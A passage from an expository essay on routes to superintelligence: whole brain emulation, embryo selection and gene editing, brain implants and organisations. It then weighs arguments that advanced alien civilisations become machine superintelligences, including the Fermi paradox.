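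A wiring map also leaves out much of what a model needs, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists have to measure this in living brains. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion readings a second, 860,000 times as many. Even in the worm, no one has recorded more than about half of the neurons at once. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who said in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if emulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. It was still open in 2025, mainly because of a lack of data.

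Learning may be the hardest part to copy. Most existing models keep the strength of every synapse fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, argues that such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could never form a new memory. To work out the rules of learning, researchers need to watch the same synapses change over hours and days, but the methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue. Errors in the rules might change an emulation's moods and how it learns, as long-term drug use does in a person. An emulation that can't learn wouldn't meet most definitions of human-level intelligence.

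Schons expects a convincing model of a fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years and a mouse in the 2030s. He expects a human model by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows an extra 20 to 50 years for it. He expects the first human model to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of any particular person.

Schons, who gave these dates, found the idea absurd in 2023 and has since spent a year studying it. He may be too optimistic, as Dalrymple was, but even his central estimate is more than twenty years away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The memo's author agrees with Schons's dates and expects human-level AI first, probably within five to ten years. Experts in the survey described earlier disagreed sharply about emulation.

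AI could speed up brain emulation by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but chemicals would still take time to penetrate tissue, and microscopes would still have to photograph it. The memo estimates that even a superintelligent machine would need roughly a year to produce a human emulation, which would then arrive after the first superintelligence.

### A faster copy of the same mind

An emulation of a physicist that ran a hundred times faster than she did could get through a forty-year career in about five months. But it would have only the ideas she would have had with more time, and it still couldn't solve a problem that she could never have solved. Making a brain run faster doesn't give it better concepts or a larger working memory, so at first the emulation would be a speed superintelligence at most.

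Even running emulations fast would be expensive. The memo estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-type AI chips, mainly to store the state of its synapses. It uses a forecast of about 40 million AI chips worldwide at the end of 2026, which could run only 2,000 emulations if 20,000 chips each is typical. With the same number of chips per unit of thinking, matching the 200,000 person-years in DeepMind's definition of ASI within one year would take four billion chips, a hundred times the world's stock. Better software could greatly reduce the number of chips needed, but it would also make rival AI systems cheaper.

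Copying emulations would make it easier to go beyond human thinking. Researchers could save an emulation, enlarge one brain region, test the result overnight, and restore the original if the change did harm. They would need some idea of what to change, though, because most random changes to a brain make it worse. They would also be experimenting on something that might well be conscious.

### Partial success and neuromorphic AI

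Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book that researchers might discover how a small patch of cortex learns before they could emulate a whole brain. Engineers could then use the principle in an AI system without copying anyone's brain. He called the result neuromorphic AI. Early image-recognition networks are a modest precedent, since their designers borrowed from experiments on the visual cortex of cats. The ability to learn from little data is an obvious thing to borrow next, because people still do it much better than machines.

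An emulation project could therefore end up producing ordinary machine intelligence. The memo estimates that this effect is small, with $100 million spent on emulation bringing human-level AI forward by only about a day. The estimate is rough, but a small effect fits recent AI progress, which has depended much more on compute and training than on neuroscience. A discovery about the brain would matter more if current methods stopped improving.

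Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for chips whose parts signal in brief pulses, as neurons do. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Such chips might eventually run emulations or AI models on less power, but they don't provide the missing data about real brains.

### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection uses the genetic differences people already inherit. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces several embryos, and a clinic can read the DNA in a few cells from each. Geneticists have compared the DNA and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people and found many genetic variants, each associated with a tiny difference in intelligence. An embryo's polygenic score is the sum of its variants, weighted by these differences. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score for implantation.

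Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out how much this could achieve. The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = s × m(n)

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos and m(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos, m is about 1.54. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom assumed a spread of 7.5 points and simulated ten million couples. The gain was 11.5 points, which is 7.5 × 1.54.

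The result depends heavily on the spread. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and siblings share enough of their genes that only half of the genetic variance remains between them. If a score explains a fraction r² of the differences in IQ, then

s = 15 × r × √½

For s to be 7.5, r² has to be 0.5, so Shulman and Bostrom were in effect assuming a score that explains half the variance in IQ. No existing score explains nearly that much.

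Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, tested a score that explained 4.3%. They simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults and found an average gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, or 2.5 from the five that a typical IVF cycle yields. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings to estimate that even an ideal score of this kind would explain only 14%. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* uses a more generous limit of 33%, from studies of unrelated people. The formula gives these gains in IQ points:

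| Differences explained by the score | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (score tested in 2019) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 14% (limit from the sibling study) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| 33% (limit from unrelated people) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 19.7 |
| 50% (assumed by Shulman and Bostrom) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |

A hundred times as many embryos would only about double the gain. A rougher formula used by Karavani and colleagues gives 1.7 times. A better score helps more, and scores have improved since 2019. One company that sells embryo tests reports a score that explains about 16% of the differences between unrelated people, and somewhat less between siblings. With that score, choosing among ten embryos would gain about 6 points, but the company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

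Parents would notice little of this in an individual child. With the 2019 score, the child's actual IQ could easily be 29 points above or below the prediction. Karavani and colleagues looked at real families with up to 20 grown children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. Scores predict height much better than they predict intelligence. Clinics already offer selection for intelligence, but in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) warns that substantial clinical uncertainty remains and suggests that policymakers consider a ban.

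A gain of 6 or even 11.5 points falls far short of superintelligence. Two very gifted parents might have a slightly more gifted child, who would still be within the human range. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that one round of selection was unlikely to change society drastically within fifty years.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

Much larger gains would require many generations of selection. Iterated embryo selection would fit those generations into a few years in a laboratory. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. The main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is that nobody can yet reliably make working human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

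Ten rounds that each added 11.5 points would add 115 in total. With a score that explained 14%, the total would be about 61. Both figures are probably too high, because each round uses up some of the remaining genetic variation and the scores become less accurate as selection reshuffles the DNA. Inbreeding could also bring out harmful variants. Technicians could avoid this by starting with many donors, but the children would then be less closely related to the couple raising them.

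It isn't clear what such numbers would mean. On the usual scale, only about one person in 76 billion would reach an IQ of 200, so nobody can calibrate a test for it. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (2025) found that the relationship between polygenic score and ability stays roughly linear out to three standard deviations. People at that extreme scored only one to two standard deviations above average on cognitive and educational measures. There are no such data for eight or ten standard deviations, because no such person has ever lived. Bostrom's 2014 book nevertheless concluded that biological enhancement could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, and that machines could eventually go much further.

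Editing could change an embryo's genes directly. *Embryo Editing* (2016) points out that selection needs a large batch of embryos and loses much of its benefit if the best one fails to implant, while editing could improve every embryo by a similar amount. If each edit added a fifth of a point, a hundred edits would add 20 points. But geneticists often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect, so some of those edits would do nothing. Others might do harm, since many variants affect more than one trait. The first babies from edited embryos, born in China in 2018, had edits targeting a single gene, and the scientist responsible went to prison.

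Genetic selection does not shorten the time children take to grow up. If laboratories could make human eggs and sperm from stem cells in 2036 and immediately began ten rounds of selection, the children would be born around 2042 and turn 25 around 2067. Checking the results before starting a second group would add much of that time again. AI researchers can test a new model within weeks of training it. A child conceived in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, was two years old when the company began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

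### Implants and the speed of thought

Brain implants could work on adults, so nobody would have to wait a generation for results. The devices in use today mostly help paralysed people communicate. Electrodes record from neurons that would normally control the hand or the mouth, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which movements or sounds. According to Schons, such an implant usually records up to about 1,000 neurons, or one in every 86 million of the brain's neurons.

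The speeds below are easier to compare in bits per second. English text carries about one bit per letter once a reader takes context into account, so a typical word of about five letters carries about five bits.

| Channel | Measured speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, Stanford, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Attempted speech, UC Davis, 2024 | 32 words a minute, 97.5% correct | 2.7 |
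| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 words a minute, about a quarter wrong | Under 5 |
| Moving a cursor, Neuralink's own figure, 2024 | Choosing squares on a grid | 8 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 words a minute | 12.5 |
| Signals from the eye to the brain | | About 10 million |

(The earlier figure of 40 bits a second for speech takes less account of context.) These devices are remarkable for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person can communicate better by speaking or typing.

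Bostrom argued in 2014 that a faster connection between brain and computer wouldn't help healthy people much. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, and the brain takes in the meaning of only a small part of it. A student who could load a physics textbook straight into the visual cortex would still have to understand it. An implant also couldn't simply copy knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain stores ideas in its own way and the implant would have to translate between them. A phone provides most of the other benefits, such as internet access, without the risk of infection or bleeding.

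Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, replies that the bottleneck is output. People can read a screen quickly but type slowly with two thumbs, and he has suggested that implants could eventually send a million bits a second. He expects implants to connect people so closely to AI that it becomes an extra layer of the mind.

This reply answers only part of Bostrom's argument. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate that people typing, playing video games or solving puzzles make choices at about 10 bits a second. If they are right, thinking is about as slow as speech, and a faster channel would add little. The estimate leaves out much of the detail in a movement or a mental image, so an artist might gain more from an implant than a physicist would.

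Implants that change how the brain works would avoid Bostrom's objection. In a 2018 study, researchers stimulated the hippocampus of epilepsy patients with patterns based on each patient's own brain activity, and the patients' memory scores rose by about 35%. It is unclear whether the method would help people with healthy memories, and a better memory falls far short of superhuman reasoning.

With Musk's extra layer, the AI might do most of the thinking. As with the mixed group of agents and scientists discussed earlier, the person would be part of the superintelligence only if the pair could do things the AI could not do alone. No experiment has yet shown this for a healthy user.

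### Better organisations

Human groups have become far more capable without any change to the brain. Writing let people keep more knowledge than anyone could remember, and scientific journals let strangers correct one another's mistakes. Bostrom therefore included better institutions among his routes to superintelligence, and prediction markets or better ways of funding research might help further.

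It is hard to see how these would produce a superintelligence. People in an organisation still read and speak at human speed, and most large organisations already spend much of their time on coordination. AI tools would help, but as they took over more of the work, the organisation would become a group of machines with some human members. Better institutions are probably more useful for deciding how to use the other routes.

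### Which of these methods people could keep extending

Emulation becomes much more extendible, in Chalmers's sense, once the first copy works, because researchers can then change it and test the result within hours. Almost all of the difficulty is in getting that first copy to work. Repeated selection and gene editing are extendible until the useful variation runs out or the genetic predictions stop being accurate, but each real test of the result takes most of a childhood. With implants, engineers can keep improving the computer connected to the brain, but that means improving machine intelligence.

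Enhancement might still influence the outcome by producing better scientists. A small increase in average IQ greatly increases the share of people with very high IQs. About 0.13% of people have an IQ above 145. If the average were 6 points higher, the share would be about 0.47%, or 3.5 times as large. If one birth in ten gained those 6 points, the generation would have about 25% more people above 145.

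Some enhanced people would presumably work on AI. Like researchers today, those who wanted to create something more intelligent than any person could test software within a week but would have to wait twenty years to test children. Most would choose software, so the main effect of enhancing people would probably be to bring machine superintelligence closer. An emulation would have even more reason to choose software, since it would already run on a computer and could work on AI at high speed. But enhanced people might also be better at foreseeing dangers, and some might decide not to build superintelligent machines.

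All this assumes that machine superintelligence hasn't arrived by the time they grow up. The most likely reason for such a delay is a long and well-enforced ban on advanced AI. Such a ban would probably restrict large numbers of AI chips, which emulations also need. Repeated selection and gene editing could continue, but the first adults they produced would still be decades away, and governments willing to ban advanced AI might well ban both techniques too.

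## Whether advanced alien civilisations would be machine superintelligences

Some astronomers and philosophers think that civilisations that last long enough generally end up with machine superintelligence, wherever they begin. A fifty-year ban on advanced AI could decide which route humanity takes, but it would hardly matter to a civilisation that lasts a million years. Nobody has found an alien civilisation to test this claim against, so the argument relies on the age of the Galaxy and on what has happened on Earth since people invented radio.

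### Dick's Intelligence Principle

In 1966, MacGowan and Ordway warned that any society that builds highly intelligent automata must accept that the automata will dominate it. The historian of science Steven Dick (2003) developed this idea into a full argument in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. He calls a universe postbiological if most of its intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood, and he thinks we may live in one.

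Dick first estimates how old alien civilisations could be. Sun-like stars began to form about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the first civilisations could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four to five billion years ago. He also assumes that technological civilisations last more than a century, and probably much longer. Over such periods, he expects culture to alter minds far more than natural selection does.

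He bases this expectation on what he calls the Intelligence Principle. It holds that maintaining and improving knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argues that a society that turns down a chance to become more intelligent may lose out to one that takes it. He expects AI to matter more than genetic engineering because the structure of the brain limits what genes can do. In his view, a civilisation less than a century past the invention of radio would still be biological, one up to a thousand years past it might be a mixture of people and machines, and an older one would almost certainly be postbiological.

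Dick concedes that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth. He also had to assume that machines can equal human intelligence. That was a large assumption in 2003, but it is much safer now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

### Shostak's timing and Schneider's three grounds

Seth Shostak is an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), he argues that a species develops synthetic intelligence shortly after it becomes able to communicate across space, so astronomers who look for biological aliens may be chasing "a very short-lived prey". He told Motherboard that a civilisation has computers within fifty years of inventing radio and probably AI another fifty to a hundred years later. In a BBC interview quoted by Marketplace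 (2010), he allowed a few hundred years, "at least if we're any example".

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2015), in *Alien minds*, goes further and expects alien civilisations to tend towards superintelligence, which she defines much as Bostrom did in 1998, with social skills included. She gives three reasons. The first is Shostak's point that AI follows soon after radio, and the second is that most other civilisations are probably much older than ours. The third is that machines are better hardware for intelligence, because they are faster than neurons and easy to copy. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), she adds that they are also better able to survive a journey between stars.

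In UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA*, she says her claim applies only to the most advanced civilisations, and only if they survived their own technology.

Put together, the argument needs five premises:

1. Other technological civilisations exist.
2. Most of them are much older than ours.
3. A civilisation that invents radio usually builds machines more intelligent than its own members within a few centuries.
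4. Those machines then become and remain its main intelligences.
5. The civilisation, or at least its machines, lasts far longer than the transition took.

It follows that most civilisations in existence at any given time are machine superintelligences.

### How the timing works

Suppose a civilisation takes 200 years to get from radio to machine intelligence and lasts 10,000 years, counting from radio. It is biological for 2% of that time. If new civilisations appear at a steady rate and all follow this course, about 2% of those existing at any moment are biological.

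Some civilisations may never make the transition, though. If a fraction q make it, then

biological share = (q × t + (1 − q) × B) / (q × L + (1 − q) × B)

where t is how long they take, L is how long they last in total, and B is the lifetime of civilisations that stay biological. The share depends heavily on these numbers:

| Assumptions | Biological share |
|---|---|
| Transition takes 200 years, total lifetime 10,000 | 2% |
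| Transition takes 2,000 years instead | 20% |
| Half never build machine intelligence but still last 10,000 years | 51% |
| Half destroy themselves and their machines at year 200 | 4% |
| 99% destroy themselves and their machines at year 200 | 67% |
| Transition takes 1,000 years, total lifetime a billion | 0.0001% |
| The same, but 1% stay biological for a billion years | 1% |

Self-destruction has little effect on the share of civilisations that are biological unless it is nearly universal, because civilisations that destroy themselves early exist for so little time. Long-lived civilisations that never build AI have a much larger effect. Dick calculates that only one civilisation in a million is biological (the table's second-last row). If just one in a hundred declined to build intelligent machines and lasted as long as the others, his figure would be too low by a factor of ten thousand.

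The biological share also depends on what "ends the civilisation" means. If the machines kill their makers and survive, the share is still 2%. If the machines always die out too, every surviving civilisation is biological.

Shostak has bet dozens of astronomers a coffee that the first alien signal will come from artificial life. He could lose even if only 2% of civilisations are biological. Dick thinks that machines would be more interested in receiving signals from biological species than in sending them. If a machine civilisation were only a hundredth as likely as a biological one to send a signal we could detect, two thirds of the signals we detected would come from biological civilisations. However, machines might also send stronger signals than biological civilisations do.

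### One case, and an unfinished one

The only evidence for the third premise is Earth, which people still run. Laplace's rule, the estimate for biased coins described earlier, shows how little one case can establish. With no completed cases, it puts the chance that the next civilisation makes the transition at ½. If Earth completes the transition, the estimate rises to ⅔. The rule leaves out everything else we know, so these aren't serious forecasts, but 99% confidence would need evidence beyond a count of civilisations.

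A general reason why one step leads to the next would help. The step from radio to computers has a fairly good one, since engineers built early electronic computers with the same kind of valves used in radios. The step from computers to human-level AI is harder to generalise. On Earth it has depended on cheap chips, which people first wanted for other purposes, and on trillions of words of writing. A species that rarely wrote anything down might take much longer to make that step.

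The age premise also depends on how Earth's age compares with that of similar planets. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury put the median age of Earth-like planets at about 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion years more than Earth's. But many civilisations on old planets might still be young. The physicist Brandon Carter reasoned that if intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, it will often appear only near the end of a planet's habitable life.

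Shostak's point about age is more robust because it depends only on civilisations having a long average lifetime. If civilisations use radio for 10,000 years, about 99% of those using it now have had it longer than our 130 years or so.

The argument starts from Earth, so it isn't independent evidence about Earth's future. Someone who infers that aliens probably became machines because we seem likely to, and then cites those aliens as evidence that we will, has counted the same evidence twice.

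### Whether civilisations keep raising their intelligence

The Intelligence Principle is doubtful as a universal law. Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence indefinitely, as the limits on human brain size suggest, and sharks have done well for over 400 million years without technology. Dick could reply that people direct culture towards goals, whereas natural selection has none, but some of people's goals, such as staying in charge, conflict with greater intelligence. A civilisation with one government and no rivals could decide not to build superior minds, and would face none of the competition that Dick's argument relies on.

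Dick thinks moral objections of this kind may lose their force over long periods. Suppose a ban on advanced AI has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. It then has less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if the government gets better at enforcement, so that the risk halves every century, the ban has about an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely. The passage of time therefore guarantees the transition only if the yearly risk stays high enough for long enough.

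Some scientists quoted in Smithsonian Magazine raise a different objection, that machines can't become smarter than their designers. This isn't true in general, since chess programs already play better chess than the people who designed them.

Even a civilisation that follows the Intelligence Principle need not become a machine civilisation. Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because a biological mind could reach superintelligence through biological enhancement alone. Ćirković and Bradbury also treat abandoning biology completely as only one option. An article in The Conversation suggests that cyborgs, with genetic modifications and some inorganic parts, could be a stage on the way to full AI.

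Schneider's hardware argument is meant to show why machines would eventually surpass biological brains. The argument is strong for brains like ours, but weaker for a brain that engineers have redesigned, which could be as large as a building and have its own supply of energy and oxygen. Signals in living tissue would still be slow, so machines would probably keep an advantage, but a smaller one than a comparison with today's human brain implies.

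### The silence of the sky

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi realised that an ambitious civilisation would have had plenty of time to colonise the Galaxy. We see no sign that anyone has, and this conflict is known as the Fermi paradox. Frank Tipler later argued that self-reproducing probes would make colonisation easy, and concluded that there are no intelligent aliens.

Machine civilisations make the paradox worse, because probes need no food, air or company. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, works through an example. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

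½ × 10 × (3 × 10^6)² = 4.5 × 10^13 joules

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about half a day's output from a large power station. At that speed it would cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. This leaves out the fuel for stopping and the time to build more probes, but even if these made the project fifty times slower, there would have been enough time.

It would take only one such civilisation to fill the Galaxy. If there have been N machine civilisations, and each had an independent chance p of leaving something we would have noticed, then the chance that we notice nothing is

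(1 − p)^N

If there had been a thousand machine civilisations within reach, each with an independent 1% chance of leaving something we would notice, the chance of our noticing nothing would be about 0.004%. We have noticed nothing, so either there have been very few machine civilisations within reach, or almost none of them would leave anything we would notice.

One reply is that people have barely looked. According to an essay from the Caltech Alumni Association, astronomers have examined only a few thousand star systems over a wide range of frequencies. Even the best searches could detect a transmitter broadcasting in all directions only if it used about 10,000 times as much power as all of humanity. Limited searching is a good explanation for the lack of radio signals, but it explains the lack of visitors less well.

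Another reply is that superintelligent aliens have no interest in us. Shostak compares us to goldfish, and Schneider asks whether anyone would cross the universe to meet an ant. But aliens who ignored us might still want our Sun's energy or the metal in our asteroids. Dick suggests, more generally, that machines may lack the motives we expect from biological species. That could explain why some machines stay at home, but the explanation works only if they all do.

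Ćirković and Bradbury give a physical reason for machines to go somewhere else. By Landauer's principle, a computer with energy E can process at most

I = E / (k × T × ln 2)

bits, where T is the computer's temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, could in theory process about 110 times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. Starlight warms the inner Galaxy, so Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to move to the cold outskirts, where searches have rarely looked. They would be compact, like city-states, because messages between distant parts would take years.

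Ćirković and Bradbury list eight assumptions behind this proposal. The last, which they call the most controversial, is that advanced civilisations will tend to maximise the efficiency of their computing, whatever their biology or culture. They defend it by arguing that more computing helps with almost any goal, such as pleasure or achievement.

That defence supports a large total amount of computing at least as well as it supports efficiency. Their own formula for the outermost regions implies that moving a computer twice as far from the centre makes it only about 1.4 times as efficient. Collecting the energy of a second star would double the energy available, and a third star would add as much again. Communication delays between stars make it hard for a civilisation to think as a single mind, but it could still run separate projects at each one. Their paper also criticises theories in which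 civilisations destroy themselves, because these usually fail to cover every case. Its own explanation has the same weakness, since a single civilisation that preferred size to efficiency could have reached us.

Advanced AI might instead end civilisations before they spread, as Michael Garrett proposed in 2024. This would explain the silence only if the machines also died out or never left home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a disaster would be irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it struck after a civilisation had launched self-replicating probes, because the probes would keep spreading without their makers.

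Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that intelligent species die out because they stop having enough children, and that their machines, which are only tools, then stop working. Dougan infers that machines never become conscious, "otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe". But a probe, like a bacterium, doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, and Schneider thinks that superintelligent machines may well lack consciousness. The decline would also leave plenty of time to build AI on Shostak's schedule, since Dougan's main forecast still has a billion people alive in 2300, four centuries after the invention of radio.

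Two proposals from 2026 differ on what rational machines would want. Ivliev reports that Sergey Popov expects AI to make large-scale expansion unattractive, because civilisations would mostly pursue it for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that sending out a few small probes would take few resources and help guard against disaster, so some civilisations would do it. He concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation with this ability has ever existed within reach of us.

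Ivliev is right that probes make sense even for a cautious civilisation. But he also predicts that they would be small and quiet, and nobody has searched the Solar System for ten-kilogram objects. A thousand of them could be in the asteroid belt without anyone knowing. So his evidence counts against large, conspicuous machine civilisations much more than against the quiet ones he describes.

The simplest explanation for why we see no alien civilisations is that there are almost none. Ivliev cites work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who found that biologists know so little about how life begins that we could easily be alone in the observable universe. This is possible even if the average estimate of the number of civilisations is high. If there is an even chance of a thousand other civilisations in the Galaxy or none, the average is 500, but there is still a 50% chance that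 we are alone in the Galaxy.

If we are alone, the first premise is false. The others could still be true, in which case any aliens that did exist would become machines. The silence is also some evidence against the later premises, because a Galaxy full of civilisations that stayed biological, or died soon after building AI, would probably look empty too.

### What alien machines would tell us about Earth

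People often conflate three conclusions about older alien civilisations: that they are more intelligent than humans, that they are machines, and that they reached that intelligence by scaling.

The first is the easiest to believe. A civilisation with a million years of research behind it could probably have raised its intelligence somehow, whether through genes, machines or better organisation. Finding one that had done so would confirm that intelligence can exceed the human level, but we already have good evidence for that from games and physics. We still wouldn't know which route to expect.

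The second is plausible for civilisations that last a very long time, but it doesn't answer the machine question, which is about the first superintelligence. A species might use genetic engineering to become superintelligent 300 years after inventing radio, switch to machines at year 500, and last until year 10,000. Someone who visited at a random time in those 10,000 years would find machines 95% of the time, even though the species' first superintelligence was biological. Discovering many machine civilisations would show that machines tend to predominate eventually, but we would need the civilisations' histories to learn which kind of superintelligence usually comes first.

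The arguments from Dick, Shostak and Schneider don't depend on how a civilisation builds its machines, whether by scaling, by copying its members' brains or by a method that no person has thought of. Schneider suggests in Nautilus that some of the first superintelligent AIs might be roughly modelled on biological brains, but that self-improvement could quickly make them unrecognisable. Even if we could take apart an alien machine, we might therefore learn little about the first one its makers built. The machine would help answer whether superintelligence comes from scaling only if it came with records showing that something like our current methods, given more computing power and data, had been enough.
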